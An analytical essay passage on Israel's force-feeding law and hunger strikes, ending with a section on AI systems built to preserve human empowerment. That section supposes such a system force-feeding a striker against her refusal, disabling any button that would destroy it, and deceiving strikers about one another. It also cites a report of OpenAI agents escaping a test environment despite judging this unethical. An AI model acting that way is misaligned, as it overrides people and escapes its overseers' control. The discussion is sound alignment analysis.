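The public security minister criticised Eidelman for telling doctors to ignore the law and objected that more prisoners would now go on extreme hunger strikes, the American radio station WFDD reported. Eidelman answered that no Israeli law forced doctors to give a treatment they thought wrong. He was right about the force-feeding law, because the Knesset had inserted a clause saying so. In a position paper that August, more than a dozen Israeli academics and physicians disagreed with him about the ethics. They argued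 that a doctor's duty to save life outweighs the striker's will once every attempt at persuasion has failed and the danger is real.

The minister's warning was reasonable too. In February 2016 the Court suspended the detention of another striker, Mohammed al-Qiq, whom Israel accused of military activity for Hamas, on the same ground. A hospital ethics committee had authorised treating him without his consent, but according to the association his doctors did not. A detainee could conclude that he would go free if he became ill enough. The Court noted, though, that hunger strikes in Israeli prisons were becoming less common.

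### The judgment of 2016

The medical association and several human rights groups asked the Supreme Court to strike down the law. Three judges unanimously refused in September 2016. Elyakim Rubinstein, the deputy president, accepted that the law infringed a prisoner's autonomy and, to a lesser extent, his freedom of expression. He therefore had to decide whether the infringement served a proper purpose and went no further than necessary.

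Rubinstein's main reason was the sanctity of life. Without life, he wrote, there is no person left to have dignity. He drew on the duty of rescue in Jewish law, which some authorities apply even to a person who asks not to be saved, and on an earlier Israeli case in which surgeons operated on a drug offender against his will after he had swallowed bags of heroin. This reasoning alone would justify treating any patient who refused to be saved, which Israeli law doesn't generally allow, so his argument also depended on custody. Rubinstein held that the state has a special duty to protect the people it locks up, and that their autonomy carries less weight than a free person's.

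Justice Menachem Mazuz added the familiar argument that a striker does not want to die, so feeding him mainly takes away his ability to strike, and Israeli prisoners have no right to strike. Refusing food is a disciplinary offence in Israeli prisons. Mazuz's argument does not account for the tube being put into the striker's body, whatever the striker's aim.

The petitioners' best practical argument was that doctors already had a method that worked. A doctor who promises not to use force can often persuade a striker to accept tests, vitamins or a drip, and no striker had died in recent years. The threat of a court order would damage the striker's trust in the doctor. Rubinstein replied that nobody could guarantee the same result every time, particularly in a mass strike. His point is fair, but the two recent cases he discussed, Allan's and al-Qiq's, had both ended without use of the law.

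Their objection to the security clause was stronger. The government said that a striker's death could set off violence in which others died, and supported this with a secret assessment by the General Security Service. But Mazuz pointed out that treatment that saves the prisoner also prevents any violence his death would cause. The judge then has no need to consider security separately. The clause can affect the outcome only when the medical case is doubtful, and then it could lead the judge to approve force for reasons unrelated to the patient. The government's lawyer had practically conceded this by telling the Court that a judge would consider security only if undecided.

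Mazuz knew of no other country that had put such a consideration into its law. He wanted judges to rule on the medical conditions before they heard any security evidence, and he suggested that the state consider repealing the clause. Rubinstein agreed only that judges should rule on the medical conditions first.

He treated the Tokyo and Malta declarations as ethical positions without legal force, perhaps prompted by the cruelty of other countries. Yet he also cited doctors' freedom to refuse as one reason the law was proportionate. Government lawyers had gone further, arguing that if no doctor agreed to act on a judge's permission, the law would go unused and do no harm. In Switzerland, by contrast, a court had threatened Bernard Rappaz's doctor with prosecution.

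### Whether anyone has used the law

When the Supreme Court ruled on the law, it noted that the law was still untested. DW reported at the time that officials had not announced any force-feeding since the law passed. Three Palestinians were then on hunger strike, two of them for more than 60 days, according to *Israeli high court upholds force-feeding “torture”*, a report by the pro-Palestinian news site The Electronic Intifada. At the end of 2016, two more strikers were in hospital near Tel Aviv, refusing even blood tests and heart monitoring. +972 Magazine's *Israeli doctors refusing to force feed Palestinian hunger strikers* reported that the state had not yet used the law against anyone.

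The government tried to get around the doctors' refusal during a mass strike in 2017. IBTimes UK's *Israeli doctors forced to find replacement physicians to carry out forced feeding* reported that about 870 prisoners were still fasting after three weeks, and that the Health Ministry had written to hospitals saying doctors who would not force-feed had to find colleagues who would. This reverses the Malta declaration, under which a doctor who cannot respect a refusal of food should find one who can. Eidelman repeated that no doctor should take part. The strike ended after 40 days, apparently without any force-feeding.

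There has been no reliable report of a force-feeding under the law since then. An application involves the Attorney General, a judge, an ethics committee and a defence lawyer, so even a closed hearing would be difficult to keep secret for long. Strikers may still have been treated against their will, because ethics committees can still authorise treatment under the older law and doctors can treat an unconscious patient in an emergency.

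A more serious allegation has emerged since the war in Gaza began in October 2023. Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, wrote in her report *Torture and genocide* that Israeli prison doctors and forensic staff had taken part in force-feeding hunger strikers, among other abuses. The People's Health Movement (2026), an international network of health activists, quotes her in a letter urging the World Medical Association to suspend its Israeli member. The letter gives no date, prison or patient for the force-feeding, so it does not corroborate her claim. The passage it quotes does not mention a court order either. If the allegation is true, prison staff probably acted outside the 2015 law and without its safeguards.

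The association has published answers to other accusations. In April 2024, its chairman and the head of its ethics board wrote to the *Lancet* that prisoners at Sde Teiman, a military detention camp, were receiving appropriate medical care. The association has apparently not answered the claim about force-feeding, though its policy still forbids the practice. The 2014 letter to the World Medical Association, which the European branch of the same network signed, cited the Israeli association's opposition to the bill to support its case.

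### The death of Khader Adnan

Khader Adnan, a prominent member of Islamic Jihad, went on hunger strike several times before 2023, and a 66-day fast in 2012 helped him win release from administrative detention. Israel arrested him again on 5 February 2023, and he stopped eating at once. This time he was awaiting trial in a military court on terrorism-related charges. He died on 2 May, on day 86 or 87 of the strike, depending on whether one counts the day of his arrest.

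A doctor from Physicians for Human Rights Israel, a campaign group, visited him in prison shortly before his death. She warned that he was about to die and called for his urgent transfer to a hospital where staff could watch him closely. The authorities left him in a prison medical facility, and the military court declined to order his release on health grounds. Guards found him unconscious in his cell early on 2 May. There is no public sign that the Prison Service had asked a judge for permission to treat him under the 2015 law.

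The Prison Service said Adnan had refused medical tests and treatment. The Palestinian prime minister, Mohammad Shtayyeh, called his death a "deliberate assassination". Adnan's refusal of treatment makes that claim hard to support, but it doesn't answer the complaint that he should have been in hospital. In 2013 Israel's Health Ministry had told hospitals to admit security prisoners after 28 days without food, even if they objected to treatment, and Adnan had gone three times as long. Hospital staff might have noticed his collapse sooner, though if he had also refused resuscitation in advance, the Malta declaration would have required them to let him die.

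His death also supported part of the government's case for the law. Armed groups in Gaza fired rockets into Israel within hours, and Israel bombed the territory, much as the General Security Service had warned. The risk of such violence was a reason to keep him alive, but hospital care, a settlement or release could also have done that.

Supporters of the law can argue that the association's stand left men like Adnan to die. But nobody appears to have asked a hospital doctor to force-feed him, so it is impossible to say whether a doctor would have agreed or whether he would have survived the feeding. There are also too few recorded deaths to show whether force-feeding saves lives overall. One hunger striker has died of starvation since the law passed, and three died after being force-fed in earlier decades, if Al Mezan's count is right.

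*The land of no milk and no honey*, an article on the Israeli debate, separates the question of whether a state should force-feed prisoners from the question of whether health professionals should do it. The Knesset addressed only the first question when it authorized force-feeding. Doctors refused to carry it out, so the government could not easily use its new legal power. Officials turned to other methods, including a proposed deportation, a search for more willing doctors, and emergency treatment after a striker collapsed, despite the risks of waiting that long.

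The law probably went unused for other reasons besides the doctors' refusal. The government also wanted to avoid international criticism, and it could resolve the 2015 and 2016 cases more easily by suspending the administrative detention orders the strikers were protesting against. Allan survived after doctors treated him and the Court suspended his order. Adnan, however, was facing trial, and the military court refused to release him.

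## What an AI system built to protect people's options would do

Israel's force-feeding law went unused partly because doctors refused to apply it. An AI system that controlled a person's food and medical care might not need a doctor. Some researchers have proposed AI systems whose objective is to protect people's ability to choose. If such a system had custody of a hunger striker, the simplest calculation would lead it to force-feed them once the fast became dangerous. That result depends on how much weight the system gives to the future and on whether a fixed rule limits what it may do to people.

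The researchers write about self-harm, paternalism and refused help in general. They don't draw on the record of force-feeding, so applying their ideas to hunger strikers is an extrapolation.

### Counting what a person can bring about

In AI research, "empowerment" measures how far an agent's choice of action determines what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and the later state of the world. Engineers use channel capacity to measure how much information a telephone line can carry. A person with four possible actions has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment if each action has a different and certain result, and none if all four lead to the same result. In 2017, Salge and Polani proposed that robots should protect human empowerment, as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics.

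Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that this number has no clear connection to people's goals. It also ignores human error, so a robot maximising it would offer a person as many options as possible, even if they couldn't cope with them. Heitzig and Potham's own measure counts the goals a person could attain:

1. List the goals the person might have. A goal is any set of states of the world that someone might want. The system does not try to find out which goal the person actually has.
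2. For each goal, estimate the chance that the person would attain it by trying, and reduce it for delay.
3. Square each of these numbers, add them up and take the logarithm to base 2. The result is the person's power in bits.

Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable outcomes. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, can get any one of them with a probability of at most ½, and so has log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

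The system then combines the scores of everyone affected, giving extra weight to people with little power, and adds up the combined scores over time with a discount factor that makes later power count for less. In an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) set the weights so that no number of new choices for one person could make up for taking away another person's last choice between two outcomes.

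### The prediction about self-harm

Giving someone the means to harm themselves adds an option now, but using them may remove many options later. Heitzig and Potham predict, "without formal analysis", that a system that gives weight to people's future power will supply the means only if it expects that the person will most probably not use them.

Their earlier paper contains a small formal model of the same problem, in which a robot can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. If the person has 100 options while awake and the discount factor is 0.99 per time step, the robot supplies the pill only if the chance of the person taking it at any step is below about one in a million, which is a much stricter condition than "most probably not" suggests.

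All of this is theory about very simple models. The only experiment in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper used a small simulated grid in which a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the way so that a simulated human could reach more squares. The robot learned this in all five training runs, but the simulated human could not harm itself. Developers train today's language models by other methods, mainly human ratings and written principles. The prediction describes what one proposed objective implies, and nobody has observed an AI system behaving this way towards a person who refuses to be saved.

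### A worked example

This illustration uses invented figures and adds up power over time as a plain discounted sum, one of three forms that Heitzig and Potham's axioms allow.

A hunger striker is so weak that another day without food will kill her. An AI system controls her care and can feed her by force. While she is alive, she can bring about any of eight outcomes with certainty, so she has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. If she dies, she has nothing left to choose between, so she has 0 bits.

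The system considers giving her a binding right to refuse food for one day. The right has to be binding because she can't bring anything about by refusing if the system may overrule her. Dying by her own decision then becomes a ninth outcome, and her power that day rises by about 0.17 bits, from 3 to log₂ 9, or about 3.17.

If she uses the right, she loses 3 bits on every later day. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, tomorrow counts for 99 per cent of today and the day after for about 98 per cent, so the total loss is 3 × (0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + …) = 3 × 99 = 297 bits.

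The system gains by granting the right only if the chance of her using it, multiplied by 297, is less than 0.17, which means a chance below about 1 in 1,750. In effect, it grants the right only to people who are almost certain not to use it. A determined striker will almost certainly use it, so the system withholds the right and feeds her.

Earlier in the fast, the same calculation favours leaving her alone, because one more day without food would not kill her. The system would wait until her daily risk of death passed its threshold, then step in. This resembles what the European Court of Human Rights permits, though her risk would probably reach 1 in 1,750 well before a state could convincingly show that feeding was necessary to save her life.

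Counting the harm done by force-feeding doesn't change the answer much, because years in a restraint chair would still score better than dying. Suppose the feeding has to continue indefinitely and leaves her with only two outcomes to choose between. She then has 1 bit a day, for a total of 100 bits, while one last day of freedom followed by death scores 3.17 bits.

The number of options she starts with matters more, and its effect is perverse, because a custodian that had already taken away nearly all her choices would be readier to let her die. If she could bring about only two outcomes to begin with, the right would add 0.58 bits and using it would remove 99, so the threshold would rise to about 1 in 170. If she had no choices left, the system would always grant the right.

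Heitzig and Potham prefer a different sum, which makes the system stricter by penalising periods of very low power more heavily. For a person with eight options, their formula for the coma pill gives a threshold of about 1 in 6,200.

It is also unclear how the system would estimate the chance that she uses the right. The 2025 version treats a person's goals as random draws from the list of possible goals, all equally likely. Taken literally, this means anyone with nine attainable outcomes would choose death one time in nine, so nobody would get the right to refuse food, whether or not they were on hunger strike. The coma-pill model avoids this problem by assuming a probability instead. A real system could predict each person's behaviour separately, but that would mean forming beliefs about people's actual goals, which this approach is meant to avoid.

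### Two ways to reverse the result

The weight given to the future largely determines the threshold in the example:

| Daily discount factor | Loss if she uses the right | The system grants the right if the chance of use is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only today counts) | 0 bits | Anything, even certainty |
| 0.5 | 3 bits | Below about 1 in 18 |
| 0.99 | 297 bits | Below about 1 in 1,750 |
| 0.9999 | About 30,000 bits | Below about 1 in 177,000 |

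To always respect her refusal, a system would have to ignore the future almost completely. If the striker is certain to use her right to refuse, the discount factor must be below about 0.05, so power tomorrow counts for less than about a twentieth of power today. A system meant to protect people over decades would need a factor closer to 0.9999, because at 0.99, power 69 days away counts only half as much as power today.

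Heitzig and Potham show that their system would ask a person to confirm a command in case it was a mistake, and would then obey, much like a doctor who asks a striker every day whether she wants to continue and accepts her answer. This is one of their more reassuring results, but it depends on the system giving weight only to the person's present power. It is not evidence that the system would accept a fatal refusal if it also gave weight to the future. Ignoring the future is not a sensible safeguard either, because the same system would hand the coma pill to someone who was confused or briefly desperate.

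The alternative is a fixed rule that applies before any calculation. In *A testable framework for AI alignment*, Habdank (2026) proposes one as part of an untested plan to train AI systems in Simulation Theology, a worldview in which the universe is a simulation that exists to develop humanity. The rule can be separated from the theology. Under it, an AI system may offer help and information to a competent person, but it may not override an informed refusal, even of life-saving help. The 297 bits then make no difference, because force-feeding her is no longer among the actions the system may compare.

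Habdank's rule changes when the system cannot know what the person wants, for example because they are unconscious or in shock. The system then helps, because death would end all of the person's choices, including the choice to refuse help later. This works well for a stranger found collapsed in the street. A hunger striker who left written instructions has made her choice known, and the rule should arguably protect that choice, but it does not mention advance refusals.

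Under the rule, somebody must also decide whether she is competent. If the system decides this and otherwise still tries to maximise future options, it scores better by finding that she is not competent, because it is then allowed to feed her. The rule would therefore need an assessor outside the system, like the independent doctor in the Tokyo declaration.

### When overriding a choice is unjustified

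London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, give reasons for such a rule. They start from the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be. Heitzig and Potham also drew on Sen, but London and Heidari give a person's actual values a much larger role. They hold that everyone is entitled to a basic minimum, including life and bodily health, and to pursue a life plan of their own. Some people who could live above the minimum choose not to, and respect for them limits how far society may force them to live above it.

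The limit is not absolute. Society might reasonably prohibit climbing steep mountains without safety gear, and if the reason is the climbers' own good, the prohibition has to meet the conditions for justified paternalism. London and Heidari explain these conditions with the example of a friend who, deep in conversation, boards a train going the wrong way. Pulling him off is justified because he doesn't know it's the wrong train, he would want to get off if he knew, there is no time to tell him, and being pulled does him little harm. Overriding a choice is unjustified if any one of these is true:

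- The person intervening has misjudged what the other values.
- The other is acting on informed and considered values.
- There is time to give the other any missing information.
- The intervention imposes a greater burden than the risk it removes.

A competent hunger striker differs from the distracted friend on the second and third conditions. Doctors have usually had weeks to explain what starvation does, and she has kept refusing. Paternalism that fails even one condition is unjustified, so force-feeding her would be unjustified even if the system were right that she would rather live. The fourth condition is harder to apply, because a single short feeding might burden her less than death would, but months of feeding under restraint are more difficult to defend.

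London and Heidari distinguish a person's considered values from passing desires that conflict with them. This distinction is the weak point, because a system could classify the refusal of food as a passing desire and the wish to survive as the striker's real value. Justice Mazuz reasoned similarly in Israel when he argued that a striker does not want to die. London and Heidari warn that people who act for someone else's good often misjudge that person's values, so they want paternalism kept to a minimum. If the striker is conscious, the system can ask her what she values instead of guessing.

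London and Heidari accept restrictions that people place on themselves. Someone who expects to get drunk might install software that blocks messages they would regret. A hunger striker could similarly instruct a system in advance to feed her after a certain point. London and Heidari also endorse the principle that when a person can no longer decide, others should choose as that person would have chosen. This principle supports following a striker's advance refusal after she loses consciousness.

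Heitzig and Potham could reply that they avoid relying on people's actual goals because goals change and nobody can identify them reliably. A striker might abandon her demand next week if she were still alive. That possibility is a good reason for a system to keep asking her what she wants and to look for a settlement, but a weaker reason to overrule her, because the system would be setting aside her stated goal in favour of goals she might never have.

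AI developers' published principles work differently from both a sum of bits and a single prohibition. Habdank describes the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models, under which the company aims to train them "at the level of identity, character, values, and personality". Such a document sets out how a developer wants a model to behave, but whether the model would do so while a person was dying in its care depends on how well the training worked. Anthropic's chief executive has acknowledged that models can act very differently in different circumstances.

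### How far an AI system resembles a prison

The comparison with a prison is closest when a single system controls a person's food and treatment and judges whether they are competent, and the person cannot leave it. London and Heidari point out that such dependence makes coercion easy, because whoever controls an essential service can threaten to withdraw it. Such a system might also be hard to get rid of. Heitzig and Potham expect their system to let people pause it in most cases but to disable any button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. In one of their numerical examples, the system leaves the pause button working only if the chance of someone pressing it at each step is below about 1 in 11.

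An ordinary chatbot has no such control, since it can't hold anyone down and the user can close it. The comparison therefore applies to a more powerful system that runs a hospital ward or someone's care at home. If a prison used an AI system only to advise on when to force-feed someone, the prison would still be the custodian.

Unlike a care system, a prison also has a right to confine its inmates. London and Heidari accept that prisons may coerce people if the institutions are just. A system looking after someone who has committed no crime would need a different justification for using force.

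Prisons are also usually the target of the protest, which explains much of their behaviour. Gladstone did not want suffragettes to win release by fasting, and Southern Command stopped publishing its counts of hunger strikers to deny them attention. An AI system with Heitzig and Potham's objective would have no reputation to protect and nothing to gain from winning. It would have a reason to concede, because ending a striker's solitary confinement gives her more options and may also end the fast. That scores better than force-feeding unless it endangers other people. On this point the system might treat strikers better than most custodians have.

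The system could lose that advantage in several ways. The company or government running it would have its own reputation to protect and might limit what it could concede. Someone might go on hunger strike to have the system shut down, which would make it a party to the dispute. The argument about public order could also return. Rocket fire and bombing followed Khader Adnan's death, and a system built to protect everyone's options would count the options lost by people harmed in such violence as a further reason to keep a striker alive.

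Mass hunger strikes would create another problem, because the system might deceive the strikers. Heitzig and Potham expect that their system might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour when this leaves them with more options overall. In a prison, it could tell each striker that the others had started eating. Guantánamo's rules called for isolating strikers to break their solidarity, and a system that controlled all their communications could break it without moving anyone to another cell.

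Human custodians also depend on staff who can refuse. The commander at Guantánamo could authorise force-feeding, but he needed nurses to carry it out, and one of them eventually declined. An AI system that operated the equipment itself would need nobody's agreement. If hospitals across a country all used the same model, a single design decision would replace the separate judgments of thousands of doctors and nurses, and nearly all the hospitals would make the same choice about whether to force-feed.

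An AI system could in principle refuse a governor's order to feed a competent striker. Habdank's rule would forbid it to coerce one person on another's behalf, and unlike a doctor, it would not risk losing a pension. But the rule protects the striker only if the system follows it. Habdank cites an independent investigation of OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in 2026. The investigation found that agents had recognised their actions as "out of scope and unethical" and had joined in anyway. A government that controls such a system can also retrain or replace it if it refuses, which is much easier than replacing a country's doctors.
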